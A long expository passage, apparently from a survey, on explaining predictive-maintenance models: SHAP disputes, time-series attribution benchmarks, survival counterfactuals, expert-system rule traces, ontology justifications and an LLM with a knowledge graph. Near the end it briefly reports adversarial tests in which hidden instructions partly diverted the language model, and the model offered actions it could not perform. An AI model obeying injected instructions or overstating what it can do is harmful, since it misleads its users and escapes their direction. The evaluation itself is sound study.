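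On this view, part of the dispute is about definitions. Létoffé and colleagues call a score misleading when it is zero for a relevant feature or non-zero for an irrelevant one. The corrected scores meet this standard because their value function tests for sufficiency. Shapley's own rule is narrower. It requires a feature to score zero only if revealing it never changes v, whichever features came before. Revealing the valve does change the average, so the rule does not require the valve to score zero.

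The critics still have a strong point about how people read the scores. Marques-Silva quotes a 2010 paper in which Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who helped bring Shapley values into machine learning, promised that any effect of a feature would show up in its score. The example with outputs of −0.5 and 1.5 shows that this is false. Two real effects can cancel each other, so an engineer cannot safely ignore a sensor just because its SHAP score is zero.

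The scores also depend heavily on the comparison. The critics' examples, like Marques-Silva's survey of logic-based explanation, assume that all combinations of inputs are equally likely. For the alarm, this means a valve that is stuck half the time. Suppose instead that temperature and pressure are each high 10 per cent of the time and the valve is stuck 1 per cent of the time, all independently. The valve's score then almost disappears:

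| Comparison | Temperature | Pressure | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, all combinations equally likely | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.21 |
| Average, with the rarer faults above | 0.49 | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| Fixed reference, everything normal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Fixed reference, normal except for a stuck valve | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| Sufficiency, as in the corrected scores | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

With realistic frequencies, SHAP and the corrected scores nearly agree on this alarm. This does not refute the critics, since someone could choose different outputs for the two-feature model that make its effects cancel under other frequencies too. But it means a SHAP score is hard to interpret without knowing the background data used to compute it.

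The two rows with a fixed reference use a method that Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi defended in their 2020 paper *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. The method replaces hidden features with chosen reference values instead of averaging over many possible values. Sundararajan and Najmi noted that researchers had applied Shapley's formula to models in several ways, each with a different value function and different scores. The formula gives a unique answer only after someone has chosen the value function. Marques-Silva and colleagues consider fixed references inadequate as well. In the alarm example, a reference with everything normal gives the same scores as their own method, but a reference with a stuck valve gives completely different scores.

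When sensors are correlated, Shapley values also depend on how the software fills in hidden readings. Suppose two thermometers on the same bearing always agree, and the model outputs thermometer A's reading. Each thermometer reads 0.5 on average but 1 now. If the software fills in hidden readings independently of the revealed ones, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0. If it infers them from the revealed readings, each scores 0.25, because knowing B is as informative as knowing A. Sundararajan and Najmi criticised the second approach because it can give a score to a feature the model never uses.

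In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, also from 2020, Hugh Chen, Joseph Janizek, Lundberg and Lee argued that the right approach depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know which thermometer the model relies on, in case a cable breaks, needs the first set of scores. Someone studying how heat relates to failures may prefer the second, since the model only happened to learn to use A rather than B.

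### What no additive score can guarantee

Engineers often want to know what would happen if they changed a reading slightly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim proved that SHAP can do no better than guessing at such questions. Their result covers attribution methods with two properties. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the background data, and the scores for the sum of two models must, roughly, equal the sum of the scores for each model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

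Suppose a model estimates the risk of failure from one input, a pressure reading. If the present estimate is 0.7 and the average is 0.5, the reading's Shapley value must be the difference, 0.2. The value is the same whether the estimated risk rises or falls with pressure around the present reading. An engineer who took the positive value as a reason to lower the pressure would be wrong if the risk falls as pressure rises.

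Bilodeau and his co-authors extended this to any rule that uses the scores to decide how a model behaves near the present input. Such a rule has one guaranteed rate of being right when the output would rise and another when it would not. The two rates add up to at most 100 per cent, which a coin toss also achieves. The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to behave differently near the input and far from it, as neural networks easily are. It describes the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP fails this badly on a typical network.

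This further supports the critics, whose counterexamples also work by changing a model's outputs for inputs far from the case in question, which shifts the average and therefore the scores. The theorem does not cover the corrected scores, because they always add up to 1, whatever the output. But those scores have no sign, so an engineer cannot use them to decide whether to raise or lower the pressure either. Bilodeau and his co-authors recommend defining the question precisely first, and found that running the model on changed inputs can then outperform more complex attribution methods.

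### When methods disagree

Engineers who try several attribution methods often get different feature rankings. Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues studied this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, which first appeared in 2022. They interviewed 25 data scientists and used the answers to define measures of disagreement, such as whether two methods pick the same top features, rank them in the same order and give them the same signs. They then compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on two data tables, a set of news texts and a set of photographs. The methods often disagreed, and data scientists mostly resolved the conflicts with rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best.

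The tables in that study concerned criminal justice and credit, so the amount of disagreement may differ for sensor data. Any disagreement would still arise because each method calculates something different. Agreement between methods would not prove their scores faithful, because two methods that use the same unsuitable background data can make the same mistake.

### What a plant engineer would learn

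Suppose a model predicts that a boiler will use 120 units of fuel today, compared with an average of 100. SHAP might assign +17 to high steam demand, +6 to cold weather and −3 to a recently cleaned heat exchanger. These scores are in units of fuel and add up to the difference of 20, so they suit an engineer who has to explain an unusual bill. The engineer still needs to know whether the average covers last week or the whole year, because a comparison with other winter days would probably shrink the score for the weather.

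The corrected scores would instead show which readings keep the prediction from changing. For a numerical output, the engineer must first decide how much change is acceptable, for example 5 units. A reading that appears in no abductive explanation would score zero, provided the sample represents the model well. The scores would help the engineer decide which sensors can drift without affecting today's prediction, but they would not explain why fuel use is above average.

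Neither ranking shows which repairs would silence the alarm. When temperature and pressure are high and the valve is stuck, both methods rank the valve first. SHAP gives it 5/24 and the other two 2/24 each, while the corrected scores are 2/3 for the valve and 1/6 for each of the others. But repairing only the valve would leave the alarm sounding, because temperature and pressure are still high. The engineer must also lower one of them. A counterfactual explanation would show this directly, as would rerunning the model with the valve set to "working".

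## Explaining forecasts of machine wear from sensor readings over time

The boiler and the alarm each had one current reading per sensor. A forecast of wear usually needs a longer record, since a worn machine may differ from a healthy one only in how its readings change over time. Engineers forecast a machine's "remaining useful life", which is the time it can keep running before it fails or needs maintenance.

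In *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023) studied a convolutional network that predicts how many cycles, or flights, an aircraft engine has left, with an average error of 7.7 cycles. The network reads 160 successive values from each of 20 channels, including temperatures, pressures, shaft speeds, fuel flow and altitude. The data come from N-CMAPSS, a public dataset from NASA and ETH Zürich of simulated engines run through realistic flights until they fail.

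### Why a signal is neither a table nor an image

The order of sensor readings matters, unlike the order of columns in a table, because swapping two readings can turn a steady rise into a spike. Duration also matters. An engine may be healthy if its exhaust runs hot for a few seconds during the climb, but may not be if the exhaust stays hot throughout the cruise. The channels also have to be read together, since a temperature that is normal at full throttle could be a warning sign at low throttle.

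The same numbers could be arranged as an image with 20 rows and 160 columns. However, fan speed would be next to a temperature only because someone listed the channels in that order, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually belong to the same object.

The larger difficulty is that people cannot easily check these explanations by eye. An inspector can look at the highlighted part of a weld photograph and see a crack. In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) point out that experts can't tell at a glance whether a highlighted stretch of signal reflects the model's reasoning, or whether it contains the pattern that distinguishes one class from another. Numerical tests therefore matter even more for signals than for images.

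### The engine-life comparison of 2023

Solís-Martín and colleagues compared five explanation methods on the engine network and on two others, which forecast the life of bearings and fast-charged batteries. Three of the methods use a network's internals: plain gradients, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the prediction back through the network, dividing it at each neuron among that neuron's inputs in proportion to their contributions.

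The other two, LIME and SHAP, hide parts of the input. Hiding a single moment would hardly affect the forecast, so the researchers cut each signal into stretches and replaced stretches with zeros, ones, the stretch's own average or one of two kinds of random noise. These replacements mean different things on different data. Zero is a typical engine reading, because the researchers had rescaled each engine channel to average zero, but it is the lowest battery reading, because they had rescaled the battery data to run from 0 to 1. Using a stretch's own average preserves its level but erases any trend within it.

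They scored the explanations on eight measures, using 256 samples from each dataset:

| Measure | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Identity | The same input gets the same explanation every time |
| Separability | Different inputs get different explanations |
| Stability | Similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Selectivity | The forecast gets worse quickly when the most important values go first |
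| Coherence | How much the error changes when the unimportant values go |
| Completeness | The error after that removal, divided by the original error |
| Congruence | How much coherence varies between inputs |
| Acumen | Important values fall to the bottom of the ranking once altered |

Solís-Martín and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM was the most robust method, because it had the highest value on five measures for engines, three for bearings and four for batteries. Their own averages over the eight measures are less clear:

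| Method | Engines | Bearings | Batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.638 | 0.542 | 0.554 |
| LIME, zeros | 0.683 | 0.526 | 0.572 |
| SHAP, zeros | 0.637 | 0.371 | 0.552 |
| LRP | 0.546 | 0.406 | 0.460 |
| Plain gradients | 0.539 | 0.526 | 0.535 |

LIME with zeros did better than Grad-CAM on two of the three datasets. Grad-CAM's five wins on the engines also seem less convincing because two are ties at a perfect score, on identity and separability, and two more are on coherence and congruence, where it is doubtful that a high value is good. If an explanation correctly identifies unimportant values, removing them should leave the error almost unchanged, and coherence should be near zero.

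The remaining measure is stability, on which Grad-CAM scored 0.653 and LIME with zeros scored 0.554. On selectivity, the measure closest to the deletion test, LIME with zeros scored 0.835 and Grad-CAM 0.702. LIME with zeros may have had the same advantage there as RISE had on the wafers, because it ranks stretches of the readings by setting them to zero.

The researchers also tuned Grad-CAM more heavily. They extended it with two terms, one that averages the gradients over time and one that averages them over the channels. They tried 11 weights for each term, or 121 combinations, on every convolutional layer, and reported the best result. They don't mention using separate samples to choose the settings, so the scores probably overstate the method's performance.

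The finding about layers may be more useful. Engineers usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer for images, but here the best scores came from the second layer for engines, the third for bearings and the first for batteries. Each value in a deep layer covers a long stretch of signal, which can mix important moments with unimportant ones. An engineer who uses the last layer by default may therefore get a poor map of a signal.

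### Maps of an electric screwdriver's movements

Löffler and colleagues tested nine methods on six measures of their own in 729 experiments, and no method did well on all six. Even the two tests of faithfulness disagreed. In one, the software replaced the highest-scoring single points, and in the other it replaced whole stretches around them. Grad-CAM was among the best on points but did comparatively poorly on stretches. To choose between the tests, an engineer has to know whether the evidence lies in isolated moments or in longer patterns, but engineers often need the explanation to find that out.

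A random map scored 0.57 on the point test for one network, which the researchers considered high enough to cast doubt on the other methods' scores.

One dataset came from a motion and magnetic-field sensor on an electric screwdriver. The networks had to label every moment of the recording, so the researchers could check whether each map highlighted the stretch that people had labelled. Grad-CAM's maps matched that stretch almost perfectly, while most others were noisy and KernelSHAP's looked random. But the matching score mainly measures how much of the labelled stretch a map covers, which favours broad, smooth maps like Grad-CAM's. Löffler and colleagues warn that a well-placed map may still not reflect what the network relied on.

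No method worked reliably on their recurrent network, a type that reads a signal step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Neither study tested transformers, so their rankings are best treated as early results for convolutional networks. Some of their measures are still in use, including selectivity, which is used in a 2025 study of wire crimping described below.

### A counterfactual for a short signal

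Even a faithful map would not show an operator how to make an engine last longer. A counterfactual explanation comes closer because it describes a small change to the sensor readings that would have changed the forecast.

Suppose a model reads the oil temperature from an engine's last five flights and applies this rule:

predicted life = 60 − 5 × (longest run of flights above 90 °C)

The engineer wants a forecast of at least 50 flights.

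| Oil temperature on flights 1 to 5 (°C) | Longest hot run | Predicted life |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 92, 93, 94, 85 (actual) | 3 | 45 |
| 80, **90**, 93, 94, 85 | 2 | 50 |
| 80, 92, **90**, 94, 85 | 1 | 55 |
| 92, 80, 93, 85, 94 (actual values, reordered) | 1 | 55 |

The smallest change that reaches the target is to lower the second flight's temperature by two degrees. For a target of 55 flights, the best choice is to lower the third flight's temperature by three degrees, which splits the hot run in half. The last row has the actual readings in a different order, and its forecast is ten flights longer. An explanation with one score per temperature value would not show this effect of order.

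The example also shows two limits. The second flight is over, so nobody can change its oil temperature now. Oil temperature also depends on how the crew flies the engine and how worn the engine is, so the crew can't set it directly.

### How SurvCF(t) searches for a longer life

In *SurvCF(t)*, Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues (July 2026) introduced what they describe as the first method that generates counterfactuals for survival models of sensor histories. Most machines in maintenance data are still running when the record ends, so their full lifetimes are unknown. Survival models suit such data because they can learn from the fact that a machine lasted at least until then.

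Their model is a recurrent network that reads the last 20 readings from each channel. For each future interval t, it estimates the chance hₜ that the machine fails then, given that it has lasted so far. The chance of reaching interval t is

Sₜ = (1 − h₀) × (1 − h₁) × … × (1 − hₜ₋₁)

and the predicted life is the length of an interval times the sum of all the Sₜ. Suppose there are three intervals of 10 days, and the chance of failure is 10 per cent in the first and 20 per cent in the second. The machine reaches the three intervals with probabilities 1, 0.9 and 0.72, so its predicted life is 26.2 days.

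The engineer then marks which channels the software may edit and sets a target, such as a life 20 per cent longer. Starting from the real record, the software adjusts the editable readings step by step to reduce a total penalty:

penalty = λ₁ × shortfall from the target + λ₂ × size of the change + λ₃ × jumps between successive readings + λ₄ × extra distance from the training data

The weights λ balance the four terms. The third term prevents changes that fluctuate from one reading to the next, and the fourth discourages combinations of readings that were rare in training. The software also keeps each reading within its usual range. It first searches for a forecast slightly beyond the target, which leaves room to undo some changes. It then restores the edited channels one at a time, starting with the smallest change, and keeps each restoration if the forecast still meets the target. This last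 step resembles the deletion algorithm for abductive explanations, but there is no proof that its result is minimal.

Karazian and colleagues tested the method on two collections of simulated engines, C-MAPSS and N-CMAPSS, and on records of an unnamed component in Scania trucks. The full Scania dataset covers more than 33,000 vehicles. For each target, the table gives the share of machines for which the method reached that target, and then the share of counterfactuals that a separate statistical check accepted as resembling the training data.

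| Target | C-MAPSS | N-CMAPSS | Scania trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% longer | 73% / 27% | 92% / 77% | 38% / 96% |
| 20% longer | 53% / 20% | 77% / 92% | 18% / 96% |
| 50% longer | 60% / 53% | 0% / 85% | 15% / 96% |

Each search took only one to two seconds, but the method failed for most trucks, even with the lowest target. The test sets also seem to have been small, since the percentages and their spreads are consistent with sets of 15 engines, 13 engines and 66 trucks.

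The researchers say the method failed at high targets on N-CMAPSS because only unrealistic changes would have been large enough, and the safeguards block those. This cannot fully explain the results on C-MAPSS, where the method succeeded for 60 per cent of engines at a target of 30 per cent but only 53 per cent at a target of 10 per cent. Any change that lengthens the predicted life by 30 per cent also meets the 10 per cent target, so the search missed an existing solution for at least one engine.

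Karazian and colleagues conclude that the resemblance score was above 0.77 throughout, but their results for C-MAPSS range from 0.20 to 0.53. With a target of 20 per cent, at most a fifth of those engines can have received a counterfactual that both reached the target and passed the check.

In the worked example, truck 18655, the method raised the predicted life from 77.14 to 96.97 time units by slightly changing three of eight activity counters. This example was unusually favourable. On average, the method changed 84 per cent of the editable counters even for the 5 per cent target, which would give a driver a long list of instructions. The three counters changed for this truck are identified only by codes such as "171_0", so readers cannot tell what the driver should have done differently.

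### Could the machine have had that history?

Karazian and colleagues call their resemblance check "plausibility", meaning that a changed record looks statistically ordinary. Whether it is physically possible is another matter.

The check uses each editable channel's average over the 20 readings, so it cannot detect readings in an impossible order. An engine whose temperature jumps by 50 degrees between one flight and the next can have the same average as one that runs steadily. The penalty on jumps makes such a record less likely, but nothing rules out subtler timing errors.

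Holding some channels fixed can also break their links with the channels that change. If the software lowers an engine's fuel flow and leaves its exhaust temperature alone, the new record describes an engine that burns less fuel but stays just as hot. The final check would not detect this because it ignores the fixed channels. The term for distance from the training data reflects how channels vary together, but it only discourages odd combinations and does not rule them out. The risk depends on which channels the software may edit, and the researchers do not list them for the engines. They announce a test of how this choice affects the results but publish no figures from it.

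A model can also learn correlations that are not causal. For example, it can learn that trucks with a certain pattern of activity last longer, perhaps because those trucks carry lighter loads. Imitating the pattern with a heavy load would lengthen the forecast but might not make the component last longer. Karazian and colleagues intend the changed readings as guidance for operating the vehicle from now on, but those readings are in the past, so the model has estimated the life of a truck that had already behaved differently.

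Researchers could test whether a counterfactual makes the simulated engine last longer by translating it into throttle settings and running them through the simulator that produced the data. Karazian and colleagues report no such test. Until someone does one, an engineer can use these counterfactuals to learn what the forecast is sensitive to, but should be wary of treating them as maintenance advice.

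### When the data are opaque too

All these methods are useful only if someone understands the channels they point to. In *Why Industry 5.0 Needs XAI 2.0?*, Bobek, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023) argue that this can't be assumed, because industrial data is "a black box itself". They worked on Explainable Predictive Maintenance (XPM), a European project with cases from steel plants, electric vehicles, metro trains and wind farms. Companies often install sensors and storage before deciding how to use them, and end up with a large body of unlabelled, noisy and incomplete data and no written account of the process behind it. Telling an engineer that channel 14 drove the forecast explains little if nobody knows what a change in channel 14 means.

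Bobek and colleagues set four requirements for future explanation methods. Explanations should produce new knowledge about the process, because repeating what experts already know is closer to confirmation than explanation. Experts should be able to tell the system what they need and at what level of detail. They should also be able to check an explanation against their own knowledge and contest it, and someone should be able to act on it.

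In the metro case, some rule-based methods can identify the sensor or module that is behaving abnormally, but not the root cause. A maintenance team that acts on such an imprecise explanation may leave the faulty component in place. For wind farms, the researchers object to SHAP because it takes too long to compute, and to LIME because it can give different explanations for nearly identical observations.

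This short position paper draws on the project's experience and includes no experiment measuring how often experts fail to understand an explanation. Its first and third demands are also in tension. An explanation that contradicts what engineers believe may be a discovery or a model error, and checking it against existing knowledge cannot show which.

### A force curve that experts already understood

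Crimping is a good test of the argument because experts know the process well. A machine presses a metal terminal around a bare wire and records a curve of the force during the stroke. Hofmann, Bründl and colleagues (2025) collected 1,617 of these curves for *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing*, some from deliberately faulty crimps with missing wire strands or with insulation caught in the terminal. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to classify each curve as a sound crimp or one of the two faults. It classified 95.9 per cent of the test curves correctly.

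Each curve has 500 points, and SHAP scores each one. In an example the researchers published, the nine most important points score between 0.01 and 0.02 each, while the scores of the other 491 add up to 0.66. No single point matters much, and a list of the top nine would not help an operator, which supports Bobek and colleagues' complaint.

Hofmann and colleagues solved the problem with engineering knowledge from outside the model. Engineers divide a crimp into four phases: the tool centres the terminal, rolls its sides in, compresses the wire and springs back. The researchers averaged the SHAP scores within each phase and coloured the curve by those averages, so an operator can see which part of the stroke looked wrong.

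To test the explanations, the researchers altered one or more phases in all the data and trained a new model each time. Altering the compression phase reduced accuracy from 95.9 to 86.1 per cent, while altering any other single phase had much less effect. They also asked process experts which phases indicate each fault, and report that the answers supported the explanations. This agreement is evidence that the explanations are plausible. The retraining test is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems, because a new model can find the same information in another phase. A large drop in accuracy shows that the altered phase contains information the others lack, whether or not the original model used that phase.

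The colours also depend on whether the scores within each phase are averaged or added, a choice the operator does not see. For missing strands, the rolling-in phase has the highest average score, at 0.00196 per point, against 0.00168 for compression. But rolling in covers 75 points and compression covers 195, so adding the scores reverses the order, giving about 0.15 for rolling in and 0.33 for compression. The sum is arguably the better measure, since SHAP scores are designed to add up and the sum matches the retraining test result.

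The crimping study shows that highlighting parts of a signal can be informative when experts already have names for those parts. By Bobek and colleagues' standard, however, such highlighting mostly confirms what the experts knew. Wear in an aircraft engine is harder to explain. Flights also have phases, so engineers could group the scores for the 20 channels by climb, cruise and descent, which would leave 60 scores. But a high score for exhaust temperature during the climb would still not identify the worn part, because wear in several parts can raise that temperature.

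## Text explanations from rules, knowledge graphs and language models

Written rules can identify a worn part where a list of scores cannot, because an engineer has already recorded which combination of signs points to which fault. A program that runs on such rules can also explain its diagnosis in words, by printing the rules it applied. Suppose a maintenance program has two rules about a bearing:

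- Rule 1: if vibration is high, and it peaks at the rate at which the rollers pass a fixed point, the outer ring is damaged.
- Rule 2: if the outer ring is damaged and the bearing is hotter than 80 °C, replace the bearing today.

The program starts from the goal, which is to decide whether to replace the bearing, and works backwards. Rule 2 could settle this, but only if the program knows whether the outer ring is damaged. Rule 1 could settle that, but it needs two facts about vibration. Sensors supply the vibration level and the temperature. No sensor measures the peak, so the program asks a technician to check it with a handheld analyser. Along the way, it records each goal:

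| Goal | Source of the answer | Reason for pursuing it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the bearing today? | Rule 2 | Technician's request |
| Outer ring damaged? | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
| Vibration high? | Sensor | Rule 1 |
| Peak at the roller rate? | Technician | Rule 1 |
| Hotter than 80 °C? | Sensor (92 °C) | Rule 2 |

If the technician answers the request with "why do you ask?", the program uses the last column to reply that vibration is already high and that, under Rule 1, a peak would mean a damaged outer ring. If the technician asks why again, the program moves up to Rule 2. If the technician asks "how did you conclude this?", the program uses the middle column and works down from the order to replace the bearing to the two rules, the sensor readings and the technician's own answer.

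### From MYCIN to the locomotive workshop

This technique comes from MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on bacterial infections. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, call the record of goals a history tree. In their sample consultation, MYCIN prompts the doctor to say whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program prints Rule 37, separating the three conditions it has already established from the one still open, and adds that the rule would help determine the organism's family. The doctor types WHY again, and the program prints Rule 3, which uses the family to identify the organism. When the doctor asks how MYCIN got the result of a stain test, the program displays a message saying that the doctor supplied it.

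Nobody had to write these replies in advance, because every MYCIN rule was built from a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English template. The program could translate a new rule as soon as someone added it. The history tree also recorded which rules had failed and at which condition, so MYCIN could explain why it had not reached a conclusion. If the bearing were at 75 °C, the same technique would show that Rule 2 had failed on temperature, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

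General Electric's DELTA, a rule-based program, helped mechanics in railway repair shops find faults in diesel-electric locomotives. Piero Bonissone and Harold Johnson describe it in the workshop proceedings *Artificial Intelligence in Maintenance* (1983). Its roughly 530 rules captured part of a senior field service engineer's knowledge. About 330 covered diagnosis and repair, and the other 200 controlled a help system with drawings and video sequences. DELTA started with the crew's list of symptoms, chose possible faults and tried to prove or disprove each one. When it prompted the mechanic for a measurement, he or she could press a single key to answer "Yes", "No" or "Unknown", or to ask "Why?".

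The company delivered a prototype to its locomotive division in July 1983. Bonissone and Johnson called the early results promising and planned six months of field tests to check the rules and the hardware, but not the explanations.

### What a rule trace leaves out

A rule trace is faithful by construction because the software prints the rules it ran. The trace therefore needs no deletion test. But when William Clancey tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, he found the traces explained surprisingly little.

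His best-known example, from *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. Neither fact appears in the rule, so MYCIN could display the rule but not the reason for it. A doctor who knows the reason can judge when to make an exception, for example if no other drug would save the child.

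MYCIN's explanations also failed to account for the order of its questions. The program tried rules in the order their writers had entered them, so the true answer to "why did you ask about this first?" was often just a rule number. Some rules also contained conditions that were not evidence. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before considering alcoholism, to avoid a pointless question about a child. A trace prints such a condition the same way as a symptom.

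The numbers in MYCIN's rules also needed explaining. Each rule had a certainty factor, which expressed how strongly its conclusion would hold if its conditions were certain. MYCIN multiplied this factor by the certainty of the rule's weakest condition. If Rule 1 has a factor of 0.8 and Rule 2 a factor of 0.9, the certainty of "replace the bearing" would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Clancey found that the factors in MYCIN's causal rules generally mixed how likely a disease was with how serious it would be to overlook it, so a technician who read 0.72 as a 72 per cent chance that the bearing needs replacing could be misreading it.

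Clancey sorted the reasons behind rules into four kinds. Some rules are based on identifying features, such as a vibration pattern that marks a damaged ring. Others are based on definitions in the field, or on common knowledge, such as that a machine does not vibrate when it is switched off. For these three kinds, it is usually enough to state the fact. Causal rules are harder to explain, because every step can be broken into smaller steps. Explaining the tetracycline rule, for example, soon involves the chemistry of bone. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people once it reaches an idea they already know, and most people are content to learn that the drug stains teeth.

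### Swartout's remedy

William Swartout met the same problem with a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. In 1979 he asked medical students and fellows to use the program and ask him questions aloud. Some wanted to know how it calculated a dose, which a trace could show. Others wanted to know why its advice made sense. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose, and Swartout had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. A third group were unsure what the program's own questions meant. One student, for example, could not tell whether kidney function that was abnormal but not changing counted as "stable".

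In *XPLAIN* (1983), Swartout compared advice programs to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. Programmers work out the reasons for each step but leave them out of the code, because it runs correctly without them. He proposed using software to write the advice program and record the reasons as it did so.

XPLAIN started from two bodies of knowledge. Its domain model held facts, for example that digitalis and low potassium both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. Its domain principles held general methods, such as checking for anything that worsens a drug's dangerous effect and lowering the dose if it is present. XPLAIN combined the two to produce an instruction to check potassium, and stored the derivation so that it could answer a doctor who asked why potassium mattered.

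For the bearing, the domain model might include the facts that the grease becomes too thin above 80 °C and that a damaged ring wears faster without proper lubrication. A principle might be that a repair should come sooner if something speeds up the damage. Rule 2 follows from the facts and the principle together. If the plant changes to a grease that works up to 120 °C, an engineer can correct one fact and the software will derive a new limit. A program with only Rule 2 would keep ordering replacements at 80 °C, and its trace would accurately show that it had used the outdated rule.

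The drawback is that someone has to supply the facts and principles. Swartout rebuilt major portions of the digitalis program this way and judged the explanations superior, but many industrial rules are not based on such a model. Young et al. (2022) report in *Capturing symbolic expert knowledge for the development of industrial fault detection* that the rules engineers use to analyse monitoring data are often subjective, and that existing ways of eliciting them are extremely time-consuming. Clancey likewise found that doctors often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct.

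A recorded reason may also be wrong. Medical students used to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacteria with the reason that "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have discredited that explanation, although the rule still works. By the time he wrote *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey saw such reasons as a record of why someone wrote a rule, which helps the next person to interpret and improve it. He had previously regarded them as proof that the rule is correct.

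### Justifications in an ontology

Engineers today often write facts of the kind in Swartout's domain model as an ontology. Software called a reasoner then works out what follows from the written statements. Ontology researchers use the word "justification" more narrowly than Clancey and Swartout did. For an ontology O and a conclusion c, a justification is a set J of statements from O such that:

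J entails c, and no smaller set contained in J entails c

Justifications are minimal in the same way as abductive explanations, but they consist of written statements instead of input values. Suppose an ontology contains these six:

1. B12 is a roller bearing.
2. Every roller bearing is a rotating part.
3. B12 is cracked.
4. Every cracked rotating part is unsafe.
5. B12 belongs to batch 40.
6. Every part in batch 40 is unsafe.

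The reasoner concludes that B12 is unsafe. Statements 1 to 4 form one justification, because the conclusion would no longer follow from them if any were missing. Statements 5 and 6 form another. If an inspector finds that B12 has no crack and deletes statement 3, the conclusion will still follow because of the batch. An engineer who wants to correct a false conclusion therefore needs to find and repair every justification. *Finding All Justifications of OWL DL Entailments* (2007), by Aditya Kalyanpur, Bijan Parsia and colleagues, gives methods for finding them all in OWL, the standard language for ontologies on the web.

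A justification proves that the conclusion follows from the statements, but the statements may be false. It also need not match the steps the reasoner took, since the reasoner may have used the batch while the screen shows the crack. One careless entry can also make justifications meaningless. If the ontology also states that no rotating part is a fixed part, and someone records B12 as a fixed part, the ontology contradicts itself. In the logic these languages use, everything follows from a contradiction, so the same four statements would justify both "B12 is unsafe" and "B12 is safe".

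### A knowledge graph and a language model for a screw-placing robot

Rule traces and justifications explain systems whose knowledge people have written down. In *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability*, Bayer, Lohr and colleagues (2026) used written knowledge to explain models that learn from data. Their example was a robot arm that places screws into holes at different angles. Several models, including a random forest and a neural network, use the screw's geometry and the arm's settings to predict whether a screw will go in properly.

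The researchers built a knowledge graph of the models, datasets, robot's tasks and hardware. It also stores the output of other explanation methods, such as Shapley values. A worker who would struggle with a chart of Shapley values can ask a question in ordinary language, and a language model writes an answer from the relevant part of the graph. The tests used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

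Retrieval takes three steps. The software first gives the language model the question and a list of the kinds of things in the graph, such as "dataset" or "task", and prompts it to select the relevant kinds. The model then selects the individual entries where the search should start. Finally, the software sends the model the contents and connections of those entries, and the model either requests more or replies with a stop word. The search also ends if a request returns nothing new, so it cannot go on forever in a finite graph.

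In an example from Bayer and colleagues, the question is which tasks depend on the dataset from September 2024. The language model picks the type "dataset" and then that particular dataset. The search follows links from the dataset to the models trained on it, and from those models to the task of placing screws. The system's answer named this task, as did the answer the researchers had written by hand. Other systems have a language model translate the question into a formal database query. Bayer and colleagues avoided this step because a faulty query is another source of error.

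They took the standard questions from the XAI Question Bank, a published collection of things people ask about AI systems. Twenty people with professional experience in AI then rated eight answers from a developer's viewpoint and eight from a factory worker's. On scales from 1 to 5, they judged whether each answer was helpful and understandable, well structured and of a suitable length.

Bayer and colleagues describe the ratings as stable and mid-to-high. Scores in the developer role were slightly higher and closer together. In the worker role, scores for length fell as the questions became more complex, and some raters had trouble with technical terms that the answers did not explain. Raters also wanted a short summary before the details.

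The AI professionals who rated the text found it fairly readable. The researchers had checked in advance that every answer was correct, so the ratings do not measure how often the system is wrong. No factory workers took part, and the raters did not compare the answers with another kind of explanation, such as the original chart. Nobody in the study used the explanations to make a decision, although Bayer and colleagues conclude that such explanations support better decisions in manufacturing.

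A second set of 24 questions was designed to make the system fail. It did well on questions that combined facts about several tasks, models and datasets, provided the graph contained those facts. It usually corrected false premises and declined clearly unrelated questions. But it often offered guidance on actions it could not carry out, and instructions hidden in a question sometimes partly diverted it.

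One failure matters especially for explanation, because the language model treated a possible gap in the graph as a reason for its answer. When asked which task was easier, the system chose picking up screws over placing them, partly because the graph linked no models to picking. It inferred that the task was too simple to need any, but the graph may have lacked them only because nobody had built or recorded them. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025), a study of process planning in manufacturing, notes that knowledge graphs can often lack contextual links and undiscovered facts. A database query would have returned an empty list, which an engineer might have recognised as a gap.

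### Three origins of the same sentence

A technician might read, "Replace the bearing, because its outer ring is damaged and it is running hot." A rule-based program could print this sentence from its own inference. A language model could write it from the output of another explanation method, such as a list of sensor scores, or it could diagnose the bearing itself and then give this as its reason. The technician couldn't tell from the wording alone whether the sentence describes how the diagnosis was reached.

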